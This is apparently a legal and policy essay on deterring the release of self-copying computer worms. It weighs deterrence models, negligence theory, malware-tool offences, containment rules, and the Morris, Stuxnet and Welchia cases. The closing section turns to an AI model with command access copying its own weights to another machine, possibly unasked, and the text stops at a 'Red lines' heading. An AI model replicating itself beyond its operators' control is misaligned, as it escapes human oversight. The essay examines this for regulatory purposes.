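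A simplified version of this model fits the author of a worm. Let b be the benefit of releasing it, such as money or the satisfaction of seeing it work. Let p be the chance of punishment, c the penalty for the release itself, and R the extra penalty if the worm runs out of control and does great damage. Finally, let q be the author's own estimate of the chance of a runaway. The author releases the worm if

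b > p(c + qR)

Suppose that b is 10, p is 0.2, c is 20 and R is 500, and that the true chance of a runaway is 30 percent. An author who knows this expects a penalty of 0.2 × (20 + 0.3 × 500) = 34, which outweighs the benefit of 10, and doesn't release the worm. An author who puts the chance at 1 percent expects a penalty of 0.2 × (20 + 0.01 × 500) = 5, and releases it.

| Situation | p | c | R | q | Expected penalty | Does the author release? |
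|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author knows the true risk | 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 0.3 | 34 | No |
| Author underestimates the risk | 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 0.01 | 5 | Yes |
| Same author, runaway penalty doubled | 0.2 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 6 | Yes |
| Same author, release penalty tripled | 0.2 | 60 | 500 | 0.01 | 13 | No |
| Same author, higher chance of punishment | 0.5 | 20 | 500 | 0.01 | 12.5 | No |
| Author puts the risk at 7 percent | 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 0.07 | 11 | No |

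For an author who underestimates the risk, a runaway penalty of 500 counts as only 5, before the chance of escaping punishment reduces it further. Legislators would have to raise it sixfold, to 3,000, to match the benefit of release. The release penalty counts in full because the author knows the release will happen. If the author has never considered that the worm could run away, q is zero and no runaway penalty is large enough to deter the release. In the last row, the law is the same as at the start, but the author has a better idea of the danger. Publicity about earlier worms might give authors that better idea without any change in sentences.

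The same runaway penalty is a powerful threat to someone who wants the damage. An author who is sure of causing it expects a penalty of 0.2 × 520 = 104. At the sentencing symposium in 2000, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission transcribed, Microsoft's head of security, Howard Schmidt, recalled his time as a police officer in Arizona. The threshold for felony theft rose from $250 to $500, and an informal survey within a year found thieves taking goods worth up to $499. This anecdote proves little about thieves in general. Still, thieves can choose the size of their crime by checking prices, while a worm's author has no comparable way to know the damage in advance.

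### What the model leaves out

Underestimating the risk is likely to be common among people who release worms, even if it is rare among those who write them. Suppose 20 authors each write a worm with a 30 percent chance of a runaway, and their guesses are spread evenly between zero and 60 percent, so they are right on average. With the original penalties, an author releases the worm only if the guess is below 6 percent, and about two of the 20 do so. The penalties deter the other 18, but the worms that reach other people's computers all come from authors who underestimated the risk too badly to be deterred.

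Raising the release penalty gets around this mistake, but it doesn't help with authors who are overconfident about escaping punishment, because the chance of punishment multiplies both penalties. If the author who puts the risk of a runaway at 1 percent also puts the chance of punishment at 2 percent, tripling the release penalty raises the expected penalty only from 0.5 to 1.3. Morris, who released his worm from MIT to hide its origin, evidently thought he could reduce his chance of getting into trouble.

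The model also treats the chance of punishment as fixed, but the police are much more likely to look for the author of a worm that has closed hospitals than the author of one that has copied itself to eight machines. If the chance of punishment is 2 percent when the worm stays small and 50 percent when it runs away, an author who puts the risk of a runaway at 1 percent expects a penalty of about 3. Tripling the release penalty raises this only to about 4. A heavier release penalty deters much less than the table suggests unless investigators also find whoever wrote the worms that have done little harm.

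For people who work for a foreign government, the chance of punishment may be close to zero. American prosecutors have charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and six Russian officers over NotPetya, but Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and North Korea is very unlikely to hand over its own. If the chance is one in a thousand, even an officer certain of causing a runaway expects a penalty of about 0.5. The officer may also face punishment at home for refusing an order. Prosecutors can bring such charges for other reasons, such as publicly naming the government responsible or making travel risky for the officers, but the charges can have had little influence on the decision to release the worms.

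### Can a threat make people take care?

Lawyers and philosophers argued about this problem long before anyone wrote a worm, mostly in debates over whether to punish negligence. A person who does not notice a risk cannot weigh the penalty for taking it, so threatening a penalty may seem pointless.

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected this argument in *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility* (1961). He thought a threat could work without entering into anyone's calculations, by making people more attentive. One of his examples was a workman mending a roof who throws the old slates into a busy street without looking. The workman has not considered the danger to people below, but he was able to look, and the prospect of punishment may get other workmen into the habit of looking. Hart thought it fair to punish such people only if they were capable of taking the precautions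 they neglected.

The American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued in *Strict Liability in the Criminal Law* (1960) that strict liability may discourage people from taking up an activity if they doubt they can do it without causing the forbidden harm. Those who go ahead may take more care than they would if the law excused reasonable mistakes. Punishment could thus reduce accidents by changing who takes part, even if it could not prevent a particular moment of carelessness.

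Becker's model can accommodate Hart's point if the author has some doubt and can test the worm. Suppose the author thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the worm is safe and a 1 percent chance that it will run away, and that a test would show which. Releasing it untested is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Testing first is worth 0.99 × (10 − 4) = 5.94 before the cost of the test, because the author would not release a worm that failed. The test is therefore worth up to 0.94 to the author. If the runaway penalty doubles, this rises to 1.94. If there is no runaway penalty, the test is worth nothing, since the author would release the worm whatever it showed. A penalty too weak to prevent a release might still lead the author to test the worm first.

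Whether a harsher penalty for crashes would have helped in 1988 depends on how sure Morris was that his check for duplicates would work. The threat might have made him run a dozen copies together on a few machines, which would have shown him some of the trouble. But if he had no doubt about the check, he had no reason to test it, and the threat could only have worked by making him less sure.

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse, the American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue against punishing negligence. They think people deserve punishment only for choosing, without a good enough reason, to take what they believe is a risk of harming others. In one example, parents leave a small child in the bath while they greet their dinner guests, then forget about the child, who drowns. While the parents could still prevent the death, they aren't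 thinking of the danger, so nothing they are aware of gives them a reason to go back upstairs. Alexander and Ferzan conclude that the parents are not culpable for forgetting. They also think the result adds nothing to what a person deserves, so someone who takes a risk and harms nobody is as culpable as someone who takes the same risk and causes a disaster.

Hart's supporters can reply that the parents could have asked each other who was watching the child before they went downstairs, and that fear of the consequences might help create a habit of asking. Alexander and Ferzan would look at what the parents were thinking at that earlier point. If they knew that they might forget and left the room anyway, they knowingly took a risk and deserve punishment for that. If the thought never occurred to them, they no more deserve punishment for leaving the room than for forgetting later.

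A more practical reply to Wasserstrom is that people who doubt their own ability stay out of a risky activity, while the overconfident carry on. His argument still fits worms better than surgery or driving, because society loses nothing when a cautious person decides not to break into other people's computers. But a cautious researcher might also give up studying self-copying programs on an isolated network because any escape could mean prison, and that would be a loss.

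Some of this disagreement is about justice and would remain even if the threat worked. *Abolishing Felony Murder* (Farrell, 2025) describes a common compromise in which the benefits of punishment, including deterrence, justify it, but nobody may be punished more than they deserve. Anyone who accepts this limit and agrees with Alexander and Ferzan would have to oppose lengthening Morris's sentence because of the crashes unless he knew he was risking them, even if the longer sentence frightened other students into testing their code. Someone who sides with Hart could accept a longer sentence if Morris could have foreseen the danger. Hart's view seems more persuasive here, since Morris had the skill to run several copies together before the release, and only haste seems to have stopped him.

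 Morris had the skill to run several copies together before the release, and nothing but haste seems to have stopped him.

### Evidence from the felony-murder rule

American criminal law imposes a severe penalty for a result that the offender may not have wanted. Under the felony-murder rule, someone who takes part in a serious crime such as robbery is guilty of murder if anyone dies during it. Farrell describes a Florida case in which police arrested Sadik Baxter while he was stealing from parked cars. His friend drove off, ran a red light and killed two cyclists 18 minutes after the arrest, while Baxter sat handcuffed in a patrol car. Both men received life sentences without parole. All but two or three states have some version of the rule, depending on how one counts Michigan, where the courts narrowed it in 1980.

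Defenders of the felony murder rule make the same two claims as Wasserstrom, that it keeps some people out of dangerous crimes and makes the rest more careful. *Murder*, a chapter of a criminal law textbook, quotes the critics' question, "how does one deter an unintended act?" Defenders usually answer that the robber intended the robbery, even if not the death. Some compare the rule to a lottery, arguing that a remote chance of a severe sentence can deter people just as a remote chance of a huge prize persuades them to buy tickets. But lotteries advertise their prizes, and ticket buyers tend to overestimate a small chance, whereas a worm author may underestimate a large risk.

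The main empirical test is a working paper by Anup Malani of the University of Chicago, described by Ghandnoosh, Stammen and Budaci (2022) in *Felony Murder*, a report for the Sentencing Project, which campaigns against extreme sentences. According to their report, Malani ran a regression on state homicide and arrest data from 1970 to 1998 and found that the felony murder rule did not significantly reduce deaths during felonies. Farrell adds that it did not reduce the felonies either. Ghandnoosh and colleagues also cite a thesis and another study. The thesis covered the same period as Malani's paper and found no consistent link between these laws and crime. The study covered 1976 to 1987 and found that executions for felony murder, and television coverage of them, had no significant effect on the rate of such killings.

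The model would predict these results for robbery, because robbers seldom kill. The textbook cites an old estimate that 0.5% of robberies end in a homicide, which it describes as probably too high. With the penalties in the earlier example, a robber who knew this figure would add only 0.2 × 0.005 × 500 = 0.5 to the expected penalty for the crime. A comparison between states could easily miss an effect that small. The studies are therefore less informative about activities where unintended harm is common and people know it. If worms often spread further than intended, a penalty for that could deter more than the felony-murder rule does, but only among authors who know how often it happens.

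People also have to know about a penalty before it can deter them. Farrell surveyed about 500 residents of Colorado in 2020 and about 500 of Maryland in 2023, and found that few knew how their state punished felony murder. Of the 66 who reported a felony conviction, 63 did not know how severe the sentence was. The Colorado group's median guess was three to six years, when the law required life. These 66 people are a poor sample of those who might commit a robbery, as Farrell partly concedes, but nobody has produced better evidence that potential offenders know the rule. Probably few worm authors know that federal judges count unforeseeable computer losses at sentencing.

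Garoupa and Klick's *Differential Victimization* (2008) suggests that the rule may affect which crimes people commit more than how many. In their model, it protects vulnerable victims, whom criminals would otherwise prefer, but only modestly reduces the total number of felonies. A runaway penalty could have a similar effect on worms. An author might be able to release either an unlimited worm, worth 10 and with a known 30 percent chance of a runaway, or a slow one with a built-in stop date, worth 8 and with a 1 percent chance. Without the runaway penalty, the author expects a penalty of 4 for either worm, so the unlimited one leaves 6 and the slow one 4. With it, the unlimited worm's expected penalty rises to 34, more than the worm is worth, and the author chooses the slow one, which still leaves 3. The threat makes the release less dangerous but doesn't prevent it, and this effect again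 depends on an author who can tell the two risks apart.

### Penalties that make things worse

A heavy penalty can also give people a reason to do more harm after they have started. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared homicide rates over time in states with and without three-strikes laws, which impose very long sentences on people with earlier convictions for serious violent crimes. They found 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run where the laws applied. They attribute this to a few criminals who, fearing the longer sentence, killed victims and witnesses who might resist or identify them. The study shows an association, and other things may have changed in the same states. Ghandnoosh and colleagues report a similar concern about felony murder, since a robber who has accidentally killed someone may gain by silencing witnesses.

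For a worm author, the equivalent is keeping quiet. If the worm is already out of control and the author has a 20 percent chance of being punished, the expected punishment for saying nothing is 0.2 × (20 + 500) = 104. Coming forward with instructions for stopping the worm might halve the damage and the extra penalty, but raise the chance of punishment to 90 percent, for an expected punishment of 0.9 × (20 + 250) = 243. Confessing would leave the author better off only if the extra penalty fell to about 95, less than a fifth of its original level. Morris's anonymous warning was a middle course between silence and confession.

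### Certainty and severity

Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly thought that changing the probability of punishment affected crime more than changing its severity, though the prominent theories of the time did not explain why. Later research mostly supports this view. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a research review by the Carnegie Mellon criminologist Daniel Nagin, concluded that there is much stronger evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that longer prison terms do. Ghandnoosh and colleagues quote him as saying that raising an already long sentence, for example from 20 years to life, has no material effect.

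*Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* (2005), by David Lee and Justin McCrary, used felony arrests in Florida to study the effect of harsher punishment. Offenders there face much longer terms from the day they turn 18, so if people responded strongly to severity, they should have committed noticeably fewer crimes from that birthday. The drop was only about 2 percent. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, instead studied police presence in Buenos Aires, where the government stationed officers outside Jewish and Muslim institutions after a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in 1994. Car theft on the guarded blocks fell by about 75 percent, but there was little or no effect two blocks away.

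Neither study is about people who write software, who may be more patient and better informed than the average car thief. But the Buenos Aires result came from a visible guard on a particular street. Someone writing a worm at home faces no obvious equivalent, and any investigation begins after the worm has spread.

### Is releasing a worm like driving drunk?

At the 2000 symposium, Stansell-Gamm of the Justice Department used drunk driving to show how the law can punish people for harm they did not want. As an Air Force defence lawyer, she had represented drivers who told her they had never meant to drive drunk, and one who had hit a child and protested that he loved children. The law still held such drivers responsible, though not for first-degree murder, because they had decided to drink and to drive. She said the purpose was to make people decide differently while they still could. She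 expected that society would eventually view careless acts on computers the same way.

There is good evidence that laws on drink-driving can work, at least for a time. Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 set a limit for alcohol in the blood and let the police test drivers' breath. H. Laurence Ross's *Law, Science, and Accidents* (1973) compared casualties before and after the Act took effect. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, when many people drank, fell by about two-thirds at first, while those in commuting hours, when the pubs were shut, hardly changed. The improvement faded over the next few years, which Ross attributed to drivers discovering how rarely the police tested anyone. A review by Shults and colleagues (2001) found that police checkpoints cut alcohol-related crashes by roughly a fifth.

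Severity also seems to matter for people who have already been caught. In *Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), Benjamin Hansen used about half a million breath tests from Washington State to compare drivers just above the legal limit with otherwise similar drivers just below it. Those just above it, who faced punishment, were about 17 percent less likely to offend again. Drivers just above a higher limit, which brought heavier penalties, were about 9 percent less likely to reoffend than those just below it. These results concern repeat offending, so they may not apply well to worm authors, who seldom release a second worm.

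These laws target the decision to drive, before anyone is hurt. A driver over the limit commits an offence even on an empty road, which corresponds to the release penalty in the model, and the checkpoints raise the chance of punishment for it. Stansell-Gamm's comparison therefore supports punishing the release of a worm whether or not it spreads out of control, but it gives much less support to a longer sentence for each additional machine infected.

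But drink-driving is easier to police. An officer can stop a driver and measure the alcohol before there is an accident, whereas a worm that has done no damage may never come to anyone's attention. Drivers also decide repeatedly whether to drive after drinking, see other people stopped, and hear about the dangers every Christmas. Few people ever write a worm, and they have only a handful of famous cases to learn from. At the symposium, Michael O'Neill pointed out that it had taken a long process of education to change attitudes to drunk driving, and he worried that computers were changing too fast for the same process to keep up. Stansell-Gamm described a graduate student who emailed NASA to say he had broken into its system and complained when nobody repaired the hole, apparently thinking he was doing the agency a favour.

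In other ways a worm author is easier to deter than a drunk driver. Alcohol impairs the judgement that deterrence depends on, while someone writing a worm is usually sober and has days or weeks to reconsider. The drunk driver may also have an ordinary reason to drive, such as getting home, but Morris had no such excuse for breaking into other people's computers. He is more like a car thief, whom most people would think it reasonable to hold responsible for foreseeable accidents.

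The comparison does not fit a worm that escapes from a test, because its author has not decided to put it on the internet. Threatening to punish deliberate release would not have made the author contain the worm more carefully, just as threatening to punish driving would not have made someone set the handbrake on a parked car that rolled away. The threat would have to apply to how the author contained the worm.

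## Could the law act on earlier choices, such as writing, testing and release?

A worm's author decides to write it, chooses how to test it and usually picks when to release it. If it then runs out of control, the author decides whether to warn anyone. Lawmakers could penalize each of these decisions instead of relying on a penalty for damage the author does not expect. This is difficult because defenders write, test and share much of the same code as attackers.

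### Writing and possessing

Article 6 of the Budapest convention requires member countries to outlaw making, selling, obtaining, possessing or distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for crimes such as unauthorised access and damage to data. The person must intend someone to use the program for such a crime, and the article exempts authorised testing and protection of computers. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a program was designed exclusively for crime, but they also rejected covering every program that a criminal might use.

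Countries can opt out of most of the article. The United States did so for programs designed mainly to damage data or disrupt systems, and it has no general offence of writing a destructive worm, so its prosecutors must find another crime that fits. When they charged Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, over the Kronos banking malware he had helped to write years earlier, they relied partly on a law against devices for intercepting communications. He pleaded guilty in 2019, and the judge sentenced him to time served.

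Britain has a broader offence in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act. Under the official text, *Computer misuse offences*, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a program intending someone to use it for a computer crime, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. It is also a crime to obtain a program to use in a computer crime or to pass on for one. The maximum sentence is two years. The original 2006 wording, in *Part 5 Miscellaneous*, covered people who obtained a program only if they meant to supply it to others. Parliament later added those who wanted it for their own attacks.

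Under this section Morris would have been guilty before he released anything, because he wrote his program to enter computers without permission. So would WannaCry's authors, even if their worm had escaped from a test. The section therefore covers criminals whose worm escapes early, whom the damage offences may miss. It does not cover a researcher who writes a worm to study it and then loses control of it, because the researcher never intended a crime.

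The supply offence is riskier for researchers, since it requires only a belief about how others will use the code. RiskSense meant its EternalBlue code for testers, but some of it probably ended up in WannaCry, and anyone who publishes such code knows that criminals can read it. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, British prosecutors should ask whether a program has widespread legitimate uses, whether it is sold through ordinary channels and whether its developer made it solely for crime. These tests protect an established security tool better than new exploit code, which has no users yet.

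Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since 2007, punishes people who prepare a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. Some researchers responded by taking tools and exploit code off their websites. TecChannel, a computing site, reported the government's information security office to prosecutors over a password-cracking program, and the prosecutors declined to investigate. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints from the head of a security company, a university lecturer and a Linux user as inadmissible, because the law did not threaten their work. It held that a program must have a criminal purpose that shows outwardly, for example in its design or marketing, and that being useful to criminals is not enough. People who obtain real malware for authorised tests are also not covered, because they are not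 preparing a crime.

British researchers complain mainly about a different offence, unauthorised access under section 1. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that police visited Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after wrongly linking his research to WannaCry. In a committee debate in February 2026, transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer said the act treated professionals working in the public interest like attackers, and the Labour MP Andrew Cooper said it was putting companies off working in Britain. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed that reform was needed and described progress on a limited defence to section 1. Such a defence might indirectly narrow section 3A, which he did not mention, because a tool made for research covered by the defence would no longer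 be a tool for committing an offence.

In May the government announced that a National Security Bill would update the Computer Misuse Act. In *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the CyberUp Campaign called for a clear legal defence for research into security flaws. The campaign estimates that reform could expand the British security industry by up to 20 percent, but it is an interested party. The act probably does discourage some research, but nobody in the February debate offered a count of abandoned projects, and the size of the effect is unknown.

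Portugal's 2025 law provides such a defence. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) explains that researchers there may enter a system without permission if they only look for flaws, report them immediately and delete any data within ten days of the repair. They must not do anything harmful, such as installing malware. That condition would presumably rule out releasing a worm, even one meant to help.

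A ban on writing malware deters only people who know their purpose is criminal, and it is hard to enforce because the work happens in private. It also does not affect how far a worm spreads, since it applies equally to worms with strict limits on spreading and worms with none.

### Testing

A duty of containment could apply to everyone who runs a self-copying program, including people with good motives. Britain already has such a duty for genetically modified microorganisms, which also copy themselves and are hard to recall.

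Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a laboratory must work out before it starts what an organism could do if it escaped. It then puts the work into one of four classes, from negligible to high risk, which determine the containment measures. These may include sealed rooms, filtered air and restrictions on who can enter. A laboratory that is unsure between two classes must use the stricter measures unless the regulator agrees otherwise. It must notify the Health and Safety Executive before it first uses a building for this work, and it needs consent for work in the top two classes. It must report accidents at once and have an emergency plan if an escape could seriously endanger people outside. Breaking these rules is a crime even if nothing gets out, with a maximum sentence of two years.

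A similar scheme for worms could grade experiments by what an escaped copy could do.

| What an escaped copy could do | Possible containment |
|---|---|
| Copy itself only to computers set up to accept it, like the Xerox worms | Ordinary network, with a tested stop command |
| Break in through a flaw that most owners have repaired | Separate network with no route to the internet |
| Break in through a flaw that is still common | No connections of any kind, and a second person to check before each run |
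| Do the same and destroy data | All of the above, with the regulator's consent |

Most of this takes little effort, and careful laboratories already do much of it. Getting consent for each program would be harder. AV-TEST, a German testing institute, registers about 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, and analysts need to run samples within minutes to protect their customers. Regulators would therefore have to approve laboratories in advance instead of each program.

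Such rules would also be harder to enforce. Modifying a biological virus requires premises, equipment and suppliers, whereas a student can write a worm on a laptop without telling anyone. Criminals and spies would ignore the rules. The people most likely to obey are those who answer to an employer or a university, and they are also the people the damage offences fail to cover fully.

Licensed laboratories can still fail. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth virus infected cattle in Surrey, near the government-licensed laboratories at Pirbright. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains. The organisations on the site had known the drains needed repair but disagreed about who should pay. The virus was not genetically modified, and different rules covered it, but those also relied on licences and inspections. A network test could fail for similarly ordinary reasons,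 such as a forgotten cable or a laptop that someone later takes home.

Italy has extended criminal law to missing safeguards in another kind of software. Since 30 September 2026 it has had criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### Release

British law on genetically modified organisms also separates deliberate release from accident. Under the Environmental Protection Act 1990, an organism is "released" if someone deliberately causes or permits it to leave their control and enter the environment. If it gets out in any other way, it "escapes". Releasing a genetically modified organism without consent carries up to five years in prison, whether or not it harms anything.

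An equivalent offence for worms would forbid deliberately running a self-copying program where it can reach computers whose owners have not agreed to it. The offence would be complete as soon as the program started, so prosecutors would not have to count infected machines, show damage or prove what the author expected. The author who planned to infect eight machines would already be guilty at the first one. If two people each released a different version of Code Red without checking the starting number, they would be guilty of the same crime.

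Sections 3 and 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act already come close to making it an offence to release a worm, but both require intention or recklessness about some harm. An author who honestly believes that a worm is harmless may be guilty only of unauthorised access. A specific release offence would remove that belief as a defence, along with any need to argue about whether someone like Morris saw the danger.

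Judges would still need a way to tell minor releases from terrible ones. They could sentence by the risk at the moment of release, based on what a competent programmer would have expected the code to do. It is easy to judge whether a worm searched the whole internet, had a stop command or carried anything destructive. Its copying rate is harder to judge. Spafford disagreed with Eichin and Rochlis about which fault had overloaded machines in 1988, although all three had studied the code closely. The court would at least be estimating the danger of the author's own choice, rather than adding years for each network that its owners had failed to divide.

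Such a ban would restrict honest people very little. Shoch and Hupp could still have run their worms at Xerox, where the owner of the computers had agreed. It would mainly stop people who want to help strangers without asking them first.

### After release

A person who causes a danger by accident may already have a duty to deal with it. In 1980 James Miller fell asleep holding a lit cigarette in a Birmingham house where he was squatting, and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire, knew about it and did nothing in his power to limit it. The same reasoning could make a programmer guilty if a worm escaped from a test and the programmer noticed but did not try to contain it. It is uncertain how this would apply to the Computer Misuse Act, whose offences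 require an unauthorised act.

Legislators could instead explicitly require a worm's author to call a national response centre, hand over the code and explain how to stop it. Current reporting duties mostly fall on other people. Mondaq reports that, since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Britain plans to make medium and large businesses report ransomware attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. Governments can at least find the victims, but RUSI's *Private Sector Cybercrime Disruption* points out that these British measures burden them rather than the perpetrators.

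In the United States, requiring authors to report a release might also conflict with the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, partly because it applied to all drivers and most accidents are not crimes. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Court ruled that the government could not punish an illegal gambler for failing to register, because the registration law was aimed at people suspected of crimes. A duty that applied only to people who had released worms would be more like the gambling law. A duty to report any containment failure would cover laboratories generally, so it would have a better chance of being upheld.

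Even a prompt warning may come too late. Morris arranged one, but mail delays held it up for about two days, and Slammer infected nearly all its victims within ten minutes. WannaCry's authors, by contrast, could have slowed it at any time by registering a domain name. A duty to help is therefore most useful when the author has built in a way to stop the worm, and a containment rule could require that before any test.

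Leniency might persuade more authors to confess, but it could also encourage releases. In the earlier example, an author whose worm was out of control expected a penalty of 104 for keeping quiet and would confess only if the extra penalty for the runaway fell from 500 to less than 95. Suppose the law waived that extra penalty for anyone who confessed and helped. The expected penalty for confessing would then be 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the author would confess. But an author who knew about the waiver beforehand, and who put the chance of a runaway at 30 percent, would expect a penalty of only 0.7 × 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 18 = 8.2 for releasing the worm, down from 34. That is less than the benefit of 10, so the author would now release the worm.

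A smaller discount avoids this. If confession cut the extra penalty to 90, the expected penalty for confessing would be 0.9 × (20 + 90) = 99, slightly less than for staying silent. The expected penalty for release would be 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 99 = 32.5, enough to deter the author. No legislature could set the discount so exactly, because the right figure depends on how likely each author thinks it is that the police will find them.

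Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, which works partly because each company fears that another will confess first, a fear that a lone worm author doesn't have. American aviation is a better model for accidental releases. Pilots who inadvertently break a rule can report it to a scheme run by NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or aircraft accidents, so it gives nobody a reason to break rules on purpose. A similar scheme for containment failures could collect reports of near misses from researchers, who have more reason than criminals to trust it.

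### Stuxnet

Rules on testing and design assume that a careful author can keep a worm within limits. Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best test of that assumption because its authors took unusual care with it. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel made the worm, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

The plant's control computers had no direct internet connection, so Stuxnet had to travel on USB drives and across local networks. In the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), Symantec's Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien described three restraints in the code:

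- An infected USB drive passed the worm to at most three computers and then erased its own copy.
- Each copy checked the date and would stop running on 24 June 2012.
- The main sabotage routine looked for a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 motor-speed drives from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and acted only if the drives were running within a set range of speeds.

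By 29 September 2010 the worm had nevertheless infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. Symantec saw infections in more than 155 countries.

Stuxnet's check for a specific target worked. The worm also reached the American oil company Chevron, for example, which reported no damage. But the check limited only the sabotage and did not stop the worm from copying itself.

The limit on USB drives was much weaker than it looks, because it applied to each drive, not to the worm as a whole. Suppose each infected computer passes the worm to one new drive, and each drive infects three computers. The number of new infections triples at every step, and after ten steps the worm has reached more than 88,000 machines without any drive exceeding its limit. The limit would have contained the worm only if, on average, fewer than one infected computer in three had passed it to a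 new drive. Stuxnet also copied itself across local networks, where the limit did not apply.

The expiry date came too late to help. Symantec traced the first known attack to June 2009, three years before that date, and a security company in Belarus discovered the worm in June 2010. An earlier date would have reduced the spread, but the authors needed time because they could not reach the plant directly and had to wait for someone to carry the worm inside.

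It is unclear whether Stuxnet's authors misjudged how far it would spread or accepted the risk. David Sanger of the New York Times, relying on unnamed officials, wrote in *Confront and Conceal* (2012) that an error in a new version had let the worm escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer. Symantec's evidence fits this account badly. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, and from 3,280 copies Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points at five organisations in Iran. On that evidence, the worm spread outwards from the organisations the attackers had used as a way in. A version from March 2010 exploited another flaw, which let it infect a computer as soon as someone viewed the contents of a USB drive. The authors evidently wanted it to spread more easily, but its spread led to its discovery.

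### Welchia

Welchia's author seems to have meant well, but the worm raises the same problem. On 11 August 2003 a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later Welchia began entering computers through the same flaw, deleting Blaster, downloading Microsoft's patch and restarting the machines. It was programmed to remove itself in 2004.

Welchia searched for computers by sending "pings", small messages that test whether a machine is there, and it sent so many that they clogged networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September it interrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. Nobody has publicly identified the author, so the good intention is an inference from the code. Even if the intention was good, many owners might have preferred to choose when their computers restarted,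 and some had delayed the repair to test it first.

The author's good intentions would not have been a defence to a ban on release. Governments have achieved similar benefits with permission and without self-copying code. In April 2021 the FBI announced that it had removed backdoors from hundreds of American email servers under a court order, by sending a command to each one. An agency that works from a list of servers can stop when something goes wrong.

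### What a small test cannot show

More testing might not have shown Welchia's author that the worm could overload networks. Suppose each infected computer sends 100 pings a second through a router that can handle 100,000. In a test with 20 computers, the worm uses 2 percent of the router's capacity and looks harmless. With 1,000 computers it uses all of the capacity, and with 10,000 it sends ten times as many pings as the router can handle.

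Rare faults are also easy to miss. If one copy in 10,000 ignores its expiry date, a test with 20 copies has a 99.8 percent chance of showing nothing wrong. Among 100,000 copies, about ten will have the fault, and any of them could keep the worm going after the others stop. Even if 13 percent of copies had the fault, the test would still have about a 6 percent chance of missing it.

A worm's growth is just as hard to observe in a test. On a network of 20 computers, a worm has infected every machine after little more than four doublings. The test network also contains only the connections that the tester thought to include, so it would not have shown NotPetya's route through Maersk's private links. Researchers have built larger test networks, but DETER, which the US government funded from 2004, had only a few hundred computers, less than 1 percent of the number Stuxnet reached. Simulations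 can include more computers, but they depend on the tester's assumptions about how other people's networks connect.

### Which failures care could prevent

| Failure | Case | Rule that could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that appears with a dozen copies | Morris's check for duplicates | A duty to test, or a ban on release |
| An escape from a test | WannaCry, if Williams was right | A duty of containment |
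| A limit on each copy or drive that leaves the total unlimited | Stuxnet's USB drives | Partly a duty to assess the risk, fully a ban on release |
| Overload that appears with thousands of copies | Welchia | A ban on release |
| Spread through connections the author cannot see | NotPetya | A ban on release |

A duty of care can deal with mistakes that someone could find beforehand, and with accidents inside a laboratory. In the last three rows, the trouble comes from the worm's size or from other people's networks, which no author can examine fully. For those cases, the law would have to forbid the release itself and not accept careful design as a defence. Otherwise each author would have to judge whether the worm was safe enough, and those who misjudged it would be the most likely to go ahead. Good precautions could still earn a shorter sentence, which would give anyone determined to release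 a worm a reason to include a stop date.

Neither rule would have had much effect on the people who wrote Stuxnet or NotPetya, whose governments would not have prosecuted them. Either rule would more plausibly have affected Morris, who did not know that his worm would overload the network but did know that he was about to run it on other people's computers.

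## What do proposed bans on AI self-replication forbid, and whose choice do they address?

A ban on releasing worms would apply to someone who decides to run a self-copying program on other people's computers. With AI self-replication, there may be no one who makes that decision. A large AI model consists mainly of a file of numbers called weights. If the model can run commands on a computer and reach its own weights, it may be able to copy them to another machine and run there. Someone might tell it to do this, or it might do so as a step in another task, without anyone who built or used it wanting a copy.

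### Red lines

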